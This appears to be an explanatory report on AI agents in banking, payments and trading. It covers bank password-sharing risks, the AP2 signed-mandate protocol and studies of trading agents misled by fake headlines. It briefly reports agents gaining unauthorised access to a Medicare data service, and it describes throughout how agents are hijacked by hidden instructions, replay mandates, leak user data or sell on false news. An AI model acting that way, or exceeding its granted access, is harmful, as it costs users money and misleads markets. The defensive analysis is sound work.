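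Hong mentions two kinds of incident as background. In one, agents gained unauthorised access to a public service for Medicare statistics. The other was a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Both are good reasons to worry about AI and security in general, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a customer's own agent logs in with the customer's password.

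The lack of documented losses is only mildly reassuring, because a bank that cannot tell an agent from its customer may record the agent's mistake as the customer's payment, or theft using a password stolen from an agent company as ordinary fraud. The Bunq case also makes the fear more plausible, because a personal agent with the customer's password may read the same kind of payment descriptions and also be able to move money.

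### What a shared password gives away

A password is supposed to show that the customer is logging in. Once an agent has it, the bank's software gives the agent the same rights as the customer. The bank can cap transfers from the account, but the cap applies to both. The bank cannot limit the agent to viewing the account while still letting the customer make payments.

Bank of America's help page *Third Party App/Service Data Sharing* also warns that a break-in at the outside service could expose the login stored there, and that the service can keep using the login after the customer stops using the service. The bank says the safest way to end this access is to change the password, which would also lock out any other service that relies on it.

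Banks can look for signs that software is operating an account, and JPMorgan says it refuses access when it detects an agent using a customer's login. But one executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to tell an authorised agent from a rogue one. Сизов (2026) notes in *Bank of America*, a Ukrainian article about the email, that a bank may also mistake a customer's agent for a thief and lock the customer out.

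Disputes are also harder to settle. Suppose a customer complains about a $900 payment, and the bank's log shows a correct password. The customer may have made the payment and forgotten it, the agent may have misunderstood a request or followed an instruction hidden in an email, or a thief may have taken the password from the agent's maker. The bank's record could look much the same in each case. The agent's maker might have logs that would settle the matter, but the bank doesn't control them. The audit trail that the six banks requested would help.

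### A token that can only read a balance

Suppose Elena has $2,000 in checking and $30,000 in savings, and wants her agent to warn her when checking falls below $500. The agent only needs to read her checking balance each morning. If she gives it her password, it can reach all $32,000, along with her statements and her address.

Elena's bank could instead issue an access token, a long random string that lets one app do specified things for a limited time. The app sends her to the bank's login page, where she signs in, so the app never receives her password. She then agrees to share her checking balance for 90 days. The bank gives the app a token and records what the token allows.

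Each morning the agent's software sends the token with its request. The bank's software checks that the token is still valid and covers the request, then returns the balance. If a hidden instruction makes the agent ask for a $1,000 transfer, the bank refuses because the token doesn't cover it. The check is a hard limit, and the token is a simple example of least privilege.

| | Shared password | Balance-only token |
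|---|---|---|
| Whom the bank sees | Elena | A named app acting for Elena |
| What the agent can read | Everything she can | Her checking balance |
| Whether it can move money | Yes, up to her own limits | No |
| How she ends its access | By changing her password | By cancelling the token, or waiting until day 90 |
| What a thief could do with it | Act as Elena | At most, read one balance until the token ends |
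| What the log shows in a dispute | A correct login by "Elena" | That the app could not have used the token to pay |

Bank of America already offers consented access of this kind. Customers log in at the bank, can see which services use this method, and can withdraw permission without changing their password. Under its *Full Terms* for sharing through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, consent expires after 365 days, or after 180 days if the service stops using it. These limits are generous, since an agent that Elena tried once on 1 January and then forgot about would keep its access until about the end of June.

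An agent with a token could not empty Elena's savings, but it could still send her balance to a stranger or, like Bunq's assistant, give her a false message. Plaid and the app would also hold data that they might keep after she withdrew her consent.

An agent that pays bills would need more than a read-only token. The bank would have to limit the amount and the recipient, and would want proof of what the customer had approved. Signed payment mandates are meant to provide that proof. Some firms already allow agents a level of access between reading data and making payments. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. The assistants could place trades if the user approved them, but could not make payments or withdraw money.

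### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Bank of America's email told customers that they are responsible for what happens after they share their login. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) adds that this is subject to applicable consumer protections. In November, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported similar warnings from other major US banks.

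A bank cannot use a contract to take away rights that federal law gives its customers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act normally limits what a customer can lose through an unauthorised transfer. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means to use the account, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission.

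That exception is easy to apply to a nephew who borrows a debit card and spends too much, but it is much less clear how it applies to an agent, which is not legally a person and may have acted on a stranger's hidden instruction. The Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks, acknowledges that agent payments may expose gaps in the Act but does not call for immediate new regulation.

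Regulators have started to look at how banks assign responsibility for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (7 December 2026). The banks have a reasonable case for not covering a risk they can neither see nor limit, but that case is weaker if a bank gives its customers no safer way to use an agent.

### Security or competition?

The argument for letting agents in is that people already let accountants and budgeting apps such as Quicken see their accounts, so it seems odd to forbid them a software assistant that does the same job. Supporters of open banking, the sharing of bank data with other companies at the customer's request, made this argument for budgeting apps long before agents arrived. Most banks seem to accept part of it. Mills reports that they allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it.

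Users of Meta's personal agent, Muse, can connect their accounts through Plaid to get advice on balances, transactions and investments. JPMorgan's written statement to Hong was narrower than Dimon's remarks, which sounded like a ban on such agents. The bank said it refuses agents that use customers' logins and supports "secure, customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers". That wording could still allow Muse's connection through Plaid. Meta declined to tell Hong what would happen to the feature if more banks restricted agents.

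The banks also have money at stake. A customer who asks ChatGPT where to keep their savings may hear about a competitor's better rate. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, a commentator named Crone urges banks to bring language models into their own services, because "the one who enrolls is the one who controls". Another, Hawkins, thinks banks underestimate how readily customers will move their assets to companies that accept agents, such as Coinbase. Banks can also earn revenue from the route they recommend. Under an agreement reached in 2025, Plaid pays JPMorgan for access to customer data. Meta and Plaid benefit when banks give agents access to accounts.

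Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, but the two kinds of block should be judged differently. A bank can easily defend refusing shared passwords on security grounds alone, whoever benefits. It would find it much harder to defend refusing an agent a read-only token when a budgeting app can have one for the same data. The bank could reasonably ask for better protection against hidden instructions, but it should then say what protection would be enough.

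Banks would also need a reliable way to know which agent they are dealing with. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer-service company, are developing a protocol called Poppy, through which a personal agent would identify itself and obtain the customer's permission. The protocol would address one of the banks' main complaints if banks adopt it and agents use it honestly. But an agent that has the customer's password could still log in and pretend to be the customer.

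### Where the open-banking rules stood

US law gives customers a right to their bank data, but the detailed rule implementing that right had stalled. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to give consumers their account information on request. The Act defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress was presumably not thinking of language models, so the word "agent" doesn't settle the dispute.

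The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued the detailed rule in October 2024. It would have required banks to share data with authorised companies for free, through a separate connection that did not accept the customer's own password, and limited each customer's authorisation to a year. Banking groups sued, and the bureau decided to reconsider the rule. It asked the public who should count as a consumer's representative and whether banks should be able to charge for sharing data. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it.

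Neither Mills nor Hong mentions a replacement a year later, or any federal rule requiring a bank to give a customer's agent access. In the events they describe, the banks set the terms themselves.

Even the 2024 rule would have resolved only part of the argument. It covered data sharing and did not require banks to let outside companies make payments from an account. It also allowed banks to refuse access over genuine security concerns. Under the rule, Elena's balance-reading agent would have had a fairly strong claim to a token, but an agent that paid her bills would still have needed the bank's agreement.

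## The Agent Payments Protocol: signed limits on what an agent may buy

An agent that only watches a balance can use a read-only token, but an agent that shops must be able to spend money. The shop and the payment companies need to know what the user allowed it to buy, which a shared password doesn't show. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a set of rules for recording that permission. The user approves a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy or pay, and the companies that complete the sale check the purchase against it.

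AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol follows David C's advice to plan for some attacks to succeed, so it limits how much a hijacked agent can spend.

The limits therefore have to be hard ones. AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary software to carry out every check, even at a company that uses a language model to talk to customers.

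### The parties and their mandates

A digital signature is a value computed from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the document since.

The user gives a task to a shopping agent, which finds products and fills a basket. The merchant sets the price and sells the goods. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases a token for a particular purchase. The merchant's payment processor collects the money, usually through a payment network such as Visa or Mastercard.

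AP2 adds a "trusted surface", a screen on which the user reads and approves the agent's limits. This screen must not depend on a language model. It can belong to a phone's wallet or to the company that makes the agent, and AP2 allows one company to play several roles, or all of them. That is convenient, but the checks are weaker if the same company runs the agent, the approval screen and the wallet.

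The protocol uses two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card, and the payment companies check it. Each can be open, meaning it sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, or closed, meaning it authorises one specific purchase. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly. Open mandates are for users who want the agent to buy something while they are away.

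Descriptions from 2025 use other names for the mandates. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, for example, describes an "intent mandate" for the user's request and a "cart mandate" for the final basket. These correspond roughly to today's open and closed checkout mandates.

### Shoes for under €100

Suppose Jonas wants a particular pair of running shoes for under €100. He is happy to buy from either of two shops, but he doesn't want to watch the price. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* mentions almost the same case and lists the steps for a purchase without the user present. For Jonas, they would go like this:

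1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the shoes in Jonas's size, a quantity of one and the two shops. The payment mandate sets a maximum of 9,999 cents, allows payment only to those shops and names one card.
2. The trusted surface shows Jonas these limits. He approves them with his fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates. Each contains the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use it. Jonas can now leave.
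3. One shop cuts the price to €94. The agent fills a basket there, and the shop signs a record of the items and the total.
4. The agent creates two closed mandates for this basket and signs them with its own secret key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the signatures, compares the purchase with Jonas's limits and releases a payment token.
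6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks them against the current basket and Jonas's limits, then asks its processor for the money.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

Hashes link these documents. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, and changing even one character produces a different hash.

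| Document | Who signs it | What the signature fixes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Trusted surface | Shoes, quantity, allowed shops, the agent's key | Merchant |
| Open payment mandate | Trusted surface | Maximum price, payees, card, the agent's key, a hash of the open checkout mandate | Credential provider, processor and, where involved, network |
| Basket record | Merchant | Items and total price | Merchant, against its current basket |
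| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | Hashes of the basket record and the open checkout mandate | Merchant |
| Closed payment mandate | Agent | Amount, payee, card, hashes of the same basket record and the open payment mandate | Credential provider, processor and, where involved, network |

The expiry date is hard to choose in a case like this. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in the documentation last one hour. Jonas may have to wait weeks for a sale, and the agent would have authority to spend his money throughout that time. The documentation recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates and notify them about what is happening, but this advice to the agent's maker does not limit the agent.

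The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum price in whole cents, but one of its own examples gives it as 100.50, and the example for a total budget appears to be in dollars. Software that confused the two units would be wrong by a factor of 100. Signing the amount would not prevent this error, because a signature protects against later changes whether or not the amount is correct.

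### An overpriced basket, a stolen mandate and a second pair

If a hijacked agent fills a basket with €140 of goods, the credential provider compares 14,000 cents with the maximum of 9,999 and does not release a token. The agent cannot raise the maximum, because any change would invalidate the signature on Jonas's mandate.

The merchant's check requires the basket to contain exactly the items that Jonas allowed, so a basket with €90 shoes and €8 socks would fail even though its total is below €100.

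A thief who copies Jonas's open mandates cannot use them without the agent's secret key. A stolen closed payment mandate works for only one basket, because it contains that basket's hash. A thief with both the open mandates and the key could buy things within Jonas's limits, so the key needs strong protection. AP2 suggests keeping it in ordinary software that checks each closed mandate before signing, so that the language model can only request a signature.

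AP2 is weaker against the reuse of open mandates. A hijacked agent might use them to order one pair from each shop. Both purchases would be within the limits, but Jonas could end up paying about €190 when he thought he had agreed to less than €100.

To prevent this, AP2 forbids the agent's software to sign a second purchase unless a receipt shows that the first one failed. But AP2 makes it optional for credential providers, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates, so Jonas depends mainly on the company that makes his agent. Separating the key from the model should protect him if only the model is hijacked, but it would not help if the company built its software badly or dishonestly.

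Requiring the credential provider to refuse the second purchase would be safer, since the provider sees both requests if they use the same card. AP2 already relies on this kind of record-keeping for repeated purchases. If a user allows, say, one order a month within a total budget, whoever checks the mandate must track the earlier orders and the money spent.

### What retries and simultaneous requests break

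An agent can use a mandate twice by accident. Its software may resend an order if the shop's reply gets lost, run several tasks at once, or pass a task to another agent. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects a mandate after it is issued and before it is used. The researchers work at eBay, which has an interest in how agents pay, though they say the views are their own. The paper came out in February, two months before version 0.2 of the protocol.

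Lan and colleagues mainly argue that people who design payment permissions usually assume each one will be used once, for the purpose and at the shop for which it was issued. Retries and simultaneous requests break the assumption of single use. The assumption about purpose and shop can fail when many merchants share one payment processor, because a mandate meant for one merchant may reach the processor as part of another's request. Companies also keep detailed logs to find faults, so people who should not have valid mandates may be able to get copies. According to Lan and colleagues, the earlier version of AP2 made mandates expire but did not require anyone to enforce single use, and it left each company to match mandates to merchants.

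The proposed verifier is ordinary software that every request must pass through before it reaches the merchant or payment company. It makes two checks in addition to those on the signature and expiry date.

To check the context, it computes a hash from the details of the request and compares it with one in the signed mandate:

context hash = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ permitted action)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining the items. A request for a different merchant or task produces a different hash, so the verifier rejects it.

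To prevent reuse, each mandate carries a nonce, a number meant to be used only once. The verifier looks up the nonce and records it in one indivisible step, so if two copies of a mandate arrive at the same moment, only one is accepted.

The researchers tested the verifier in a simulation with a mock merchant and compared it with software that checked only signatures and expiry dates. They also tested each new check alone.

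| Checks in addition to signature and expiry | Same mandate sent again | Mandate moved to another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Single use | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Context | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Both | Stopped | Stopped |

The simpler software stopped 0% of the attacks and the full verifier stopped 100%, with no false alarms reported. Each check rejects exactly the kind of request that the researchers used to test it, so any result below 100% would have meant a programming error. The more useful result is that neither check can replace the other.

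At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. In a separate breakdown, the signature accounted for 2.5 of the 3.7 milliseconds, so the two new checks added only about 1.2 milliseconds.

The reported peak memory use of about 12 megabytes is probably too low, because the test ran for only ten seconds. The verifier deletes each nonce after a set period, 60 seconds in the researchers' example, and rejects mandates older than that. Running the test for a full minute at the same rate would use about six times as much memory, which is still very little for a server.

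Legitimate retries are a harder problem. The verifier records the nonce before the merchant completes the sale. If the merchant's system then fails, the agent's second attempt looks like a replay and the verifier rejects it, so Jonas can't buy his shoes. A real system would have to recognise the repeated request and return the result of the first one, or let the agent start again with a new mandate. The paper doesn't report a test of this case. The design also depends on all copies of the verifier sharing one up-to-date record, which is harder to achieve across several data centres than in a simulation.

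Version 0.2 deals with much of the context problem, because a closed mandate now contains the hash of one basket and the hash of one open mandate. Limiting a mandate to a single use still depends partly on optional checks. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a study of version 0.2 by researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the financial-software company Intuit, lists mandate replay among the threats. It rates the severity of replay at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 where several agents could use the same authority at once.

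### What a valid signature cannot show

AP2's designers accept that a hijacked agent may choose badly, but they argue that the user's limits bound the damage. For Jonas this is mostly true. If one shop sells the shoes for €72 and the other for €98, hidden text on the second shop's page might steer the agent there. Every check would pass, and Jonas would lose €26. That loss is tolerable, but a company that lets an agent order €50,000 of supplies at a time could lose far more without exceeding any limit.

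A signature also doesn't show that the purchase was sensible. The shoes may be uncomfortable, or Jonas may have bought a pair himself the day before.

The limits protect the user only if they match what he wanted, and the agent drafts them. In a test system built by Aviv and colleagues, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50 but ended up approving a limit of $80 with no restriction on who could receive the money. The camera then sold for $80, and all the signatures were valid. A language model was supposed to flag any difference between the request and the mandate, but it failed to do so. The approval screen showed the $80 but presented it as room for extra costs at checkout.

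The researchers propose that ordinary software make that comparison. They also want the screen to show the exact maximum, state clearly when the agent may pay anyone, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. This seems right, but that limit would have to come directly from the user, because a hijacked agent could supply the wrong one.

In one of the two arrangements that AP2 allows, the user approves the mandate on a screen run by the company behind the agent, and the company then signs it with its own key rather than the user's. The signature shows that the company vouches for the user's approval, so a shop has to decide whether to trust the company.

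AP2 also does little to stop an agent from leaking information. The payment mandate goes to the payment companies, so the shop need not learn from it that Jonas would pay almost €100. But the agent has that figure and communicates with the shop, so a hijacked agent could reveal it. Aviv and colleagues cite an earlier test in which hidden text made an AP2-style shopping agent change its ranking of products and leak user data, despite the signed mandates.

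They list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high severity in at least one type of system. One of the eight involves information about fraud risk, which Google's sample software accepts without a signature. Eight outside experts independently scored a selection of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original ratings. This is good evidence that others can apply the scoring method consistently, but not that such attacks are common.

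The team also wrote a scanner that looks for these weaknesses in a company's software. On their own test system, it found 14 of 18 threats across four types of system. It missed four of the nine threats in which an attacker manipulates what the agent reads or does before anyone signs, but found all nine of the others, such as mandate replay and confusion over which company made a request. The sample is small, but it suggests that the weaknesses signatures don't cover are also harder to find with automatic checks.

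In a dispute, mandates would still be a clear improvement on a shared password. Together with the receipts, they would show what limits the user had approved and which basket the agent bought, but not whether hidden text had influenced the agent's choice. The specification also leaves dispute handling to others, so a valid mandate does not determine who has to pay.

### Rival schemes and the state of adoption

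Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is the closest alternative to AP2 for recording a user's permission, although Mastercard developed it with Google. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes AP2 as a way for agents, shops and payment companies to coordinate around mandates. Verifiable Intent concentrates on the evidence of the user's permission. It links the user to a cryptographic key, records the limits and shows each company only the part it needs. It can work with AP2 or another payment protocol.

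Kaushik presents the two schemes as complementary. His organisation is turning both into standards, so it would rather not choose between them, but the description seems fair. Verifiable Intent shares AP2's basic limitation, because better proof of what the user approved does not show whether the agent found a good offer.

In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Google released version 0.2 at about the same time. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the transfer will keep the protocol independent of any one platform. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) points out that the transfer also helps Google stay deeply involved. The FIDO Alliance announced that members from Mastercard and Visa would chair its payments group, and that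 members from Google, OpenAI and CVS Health would chair a second group on how users delegate tasks to agents.

More than 60 companies supported AP2 at its launch, including American Express, PayPal and Etsy, but in August 2026 Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public system to test, not even a prototype. Google's public software covered only part of the protocol. *AP2 Mandates*, from the August version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for agent shopping, makes AP2 an optional extension that works only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it.

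The number of competing standards was still growing in the autumn. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported in September that the three payment companies were trying to make their systems work together. Meta and Sierra's Poppy protocol has attracted Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) says a single winner is unlikely and advises merchants not to wait for one.

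For now, an agent will often encounter a shop that does not accept mandates. AP2 has an error message for this case, and the user can then complete the purchase in the ordinary way. An agent that instead entered a saved card number would bypass all of AP2's checks.

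## Trading agents fed false news: the FARSIGHT and TradeTrap studies

A payment mandate can restrict a shopping agent to a product and price that its user approved. A trading agent's user approves much less, because the agent must decide what to buy or sell from information that changes by the minute. Anyone who can alter that information can change the trades without tampering with the agent itself.

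### From a headline to an order

Suppose an agent manages 300 shares that an investor bought at $100 each. Every few minutes, its software fetches the latest prices and headlines, reads its stored record of the account's holdings, and passes all of this to the model with the investor's instructions. The model returns an order, such as one to sell all 300 shares. The software sends the order to a broker and updates the record.

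A false price, headline or record can lead a trading agent to place a bad order. Headlines are the easiest of these for a stranger to fake. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) note that prompt-injection filters miss fake headlines, which contain no instructions.

The attacker can also profit directly by betting against a company before publishing a false story about it. People have little time to intervene because markets react within milliseconds, although TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, took more than four minutes to reach each decision even in its fastest configuration. A completed trade is also hard to undo.

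Many agents may also read the same story at once. In 2013, hackers posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account. Automated trading programs reacted before anyone checked it, and US shares lost $136 billion within minutes.

A threat model for these agents therefore has to cover harm to other investors as well as to the agent's owner. It should assume that an attacker can publish a convincing story and trade on its effect, but has no access to the agent.

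### One month of trading on false information

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tests how bad inputs affect one agent at a time. It divides the agent's work into four components: gathering market information, forming a strategy, keeping track of holdings, and placing trades. The experiments interfere with the first three. The paper lists risks for the fourth, such as delayed orders, but describes no separate test of it.

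The researchers used two kinds of agent. The free-form agent chooses which tools to use and when, while the fixed-sequence agent always moves from analysis to decision to order. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 in a replay of market data from 1 to 31 October. In the false-news test, the researchers kept the real prices but replaced news and social-media posts with invented crises and breakthroughs.

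| | Free-form agent, no added news | Free-form agent, genuine news | Free-form agent, false news | Fixed-sequence agent, false news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return over the month | 7.81% | 11.59% | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 2.33% | 4.67% | 4.92% | 0.99% |
| Average share of capital invested | 75% | 84% | 69% | 27% |
| Largest share in a single stock | 39% | 80% | 77% | 19% |

With false news, the free-form agent earned less than half of what it earned with genuine news, and less than it earned with no added news. It still made a profit, but the market was rising. The agent took more risk with either kind of news, and in both cases it had about four-fifths of its money in one stock at one point.

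The fixed-sequence agent spread its money more widely and kept most of it in cash, so no single story could affect much of the account. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to this structure. The agent was no better at recognising false news, and its decisions still followed the invented stories.

They also describe its 5.83% return as close to its normal result, but they report no matching run with genuine news. In their other tests, the same kind of agent earned only 0.91% and 0.99% when nobody interfered with it. It therefore did much better with false news, which may have been luck. The test is decent evidence that small, spread-out positions limit the damage from false news, but it gives little indication of how large that damage usually is.

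The fixed sequence did not protect the agent from a false record of its holdings. In one test, the record always showed that the agent owned shares in a company, so it kept selling them. The account allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), and the agent lost 61% of its money while the market rose. The free-form agent's record always showed that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more. Its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83% because the stock happened to go up.

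An operator who looked only at profits would have missed the second fault. Ordinary software could have exposed both faults by comparing the agent's record with the broker's before each order. The researchers kept the true record in a separate file throughout the test.

Changing the agent's instructions also did more harm than false news. When Yan and colleagues reversed the cues about when to buy and sell, the free-form agent's return fell to 0.89% and its trades rose from 47 to 391. The test charged no trading fees and filled every order at the quoted price, so in a real market the cost of those 391 trades would probably have turned the small profit into a loss.

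The test covered only one month, when the market was rising, and the researchers don't say how much the results vary between identical runs. The $5,000 account was also far too small to move prices, so the experiment could not show what happens when many agents make the same mistake at once.

### What 15 published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena, of Texas A&M University, study that second problem. Their framework, FARSIGHT, distinguishes three attack surfaces, or places where an attack can occur. An attacker can corrupt the information an agent reads, tamper with the agent's own instructions, tools and memory, or use the trades and messages of an agent they already control to mislead others.

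FARSIGHT adds four measures of robustness that follow the stages of a crash: noticing the danger, reacting, limiting the loss and recovering. They also measure security, because an attacker can cause a shock that an agent is known to handle badly.

The researchers started from 127 papers and selected 15 that describe a trading agent in enough detail to rate. Two people rated each design on nine points.

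| Measure | What earns full credit | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | An automatic alarm based on measured signs of danger | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Reaction | A halt that does not wait for the model | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Loss containment | Numerical loss limits that software enforces | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Recovery | A set procedure that starts after a crash | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Information sources | Recorded provenance and a second, independent source | 0 | 8 | 7 |
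| Instructions | No channel through which outsiders can send text | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Tools | No tool that can place trades | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Memory | No long-term memory | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Agent as attacker | No power to trade, or a way to detect and isolate a bad agent | 2 | 7 | 6 |

All nine full ratings went to designs that lack the feature an attacker would use. An agent that can trade cannot earn full credit for its tools under the scoring rules, however well its designers protect them, so the bottom half of the table partly reflects what each design is for. The zeros in the top half are more informative, because a working trading agent could have earned those points.

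Seven of the designs have published code, which the researchers audited with the help of Claude Sonnet 5.5. They ran the audit three times for each release and separately searched the code for important functions. None of the seven releases has code outside the model that enforces a limit on losses or holdings. Two run code written by the model directly on the operator's computer, so an attack that begins with a news item could affect the whole machine.

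The missing limits are easier to excuse because none of the releases can place an order. They are research prototypes that recommend trades or replay old data. The danger comes when someone connects one to a brokerage account and assumes it has the protections described in its paper. QuantAgent's paper, for example, describes a risk agent and a stop-loss (an order to sell once the price falls to a set level), but its published code has neither.

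### Three models and a fake headline

Wang and Saxena tested how three models trade on news by giving them invented market situations. In each one, the model held 300 shares and had to reply with a single order to buy, sell or hold. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash sold every time they received the report, and GPT-5.6-luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they almost always sold the whole position. Other bad news, such as a chief executive's resignation, had a similar effect on the two models tested with it.

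The models differed more when only the price changed. Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek often sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini often bought shares that had just become cheaper.

The researchers then used four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything in response to a false press release that had cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold in response to the Associated Press tweet and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna nearly always held its shares in those two cases, usually explaining that the report needed confirmation.

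Gemini's response to the tweet depended on whether the model recognised it. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when given the original wording, which names Barack Obama. Most of its other answers identified the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A test that uses famous hoaxes can therefore overstate how sceptical a model would be in a real attack, since a real attacker would write a new hoax.

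Selling on such a report may be reasonable, because genuine accounting investigations lower share prices and the test gave the models no way to check the story. Luna's answers suggest that some models would check if they could.

### How a few hundred agents crashed a simulated market

Wang and Saxena next built a simulated market for one stock, with up to 800 agents that made the same choices as the tested models. The price changed every second by a simple rule:

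price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

λ (lambda) is the amount by which one share moves the price. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when the price is unstable, because real markets have fewer willing buyers at such times. The stock is always worth $100. Value traders, who know this, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100.

The value traders' limited speed explains most of the results below. If one investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price has to fall by about $2.50 before the value traders will buy them all. In the simulation, it fell by 2.6%.

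Four hundred agents with 300 shares each hold the same total of 120,000 shares but sell them more than twice as fast. Each agent makes a decision every four minutes and sells everything in one order, so nearly all the shares reach the market within four minutes of the headline. At that speed, the same calculation gives a fall of about $6. The average fall was about 9.6%, probably because the orders arrived in uneven clusters.

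The researchers defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% below the stock's true value. Without agents, the fake headline lowered the price by only 0.1%. When agents traded like DeepSeek, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents and 92% of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused one in every run, whichever of the three models the agents followed.

The price recovered within minutes, but the agents had already sold near the bottom. With 400 agents, the investors ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares. An attacker who had bet against the stock would have profited from those sales without breaking into any of the agents.

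US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. In the simulation, the band extended 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. The headline did not trigger this pause in any of 300 runs, which used 200 or 400 agents. The orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell with the price and lowered the band.

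Agents can also worsen a crash when nobody is attacking. The researchers simulated a large, fast sale that lowered the price by 9.2%, about the size of the US flash crash of 2010. With 400 agents that traded like DeepSeek, the fall grew to 17.3%, because those agents sold as they lost money. The fall was 10.8% with agents that traded like Gemini, and it stayed at 9.2% with agents that traded like Luna. An operator could therefore have avoided the near-doubling by choosing a model other than DeepSeek.

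A faster model would not have helped, because the DeepSeek-like agents sold earlier in the decline and deepened it to 35.9% when they decided every minute instead of every four.

### Halts and limits outside the model

The researchers tested three safeguards that work without any decision by the trading model. A fast halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits cap each agent's holding and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. The third safeguard blocks any trade on a headline until a second source confirms the story.

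The figures below are average falls from $100 with 400 agents that traded like DeepSeek.

| Safeguard | Fake headline | Moderate sale, no attacker | 2010-sized crash, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
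| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All except the exchange pause | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The fast halt was the best single safeguard because it worked against all three shocks. Hard limits were weaker against the headline because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The second source completely prevented trading on the false story but had no effect when the agents were reacting to prices.

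A limit must halt the agent's trading but not sell its shares. A stop-loss that sells automatically may be sensible for one investor, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds of agents have the same one. The researchers also tried a stop-loss that sold after a 3% loss, and in 400 of the 450 runs with this rule, the price fell by more than half because each round of sales pushed more agents past their own limits.

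The fast halt can trigger even when there is no shock, a drawback that Wang and Saxena rather play down. It stopped 400 Gemini-like agents an average of 2.4 times in an hour without a shock. At ten minutes each, those halts would freeze the agents for about 24 minutes of the hour. A less sensitive setting reduced this to 1.5 halts an hour and still prevented most of the damage. DeepSeek-like agents triggered far fewer halts.

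Every agent in these runs had the same safeguards. In a real market, an operator could add them and still see the price crash because of other operators' agents, though its customers would at least avoid selling near the bottom.

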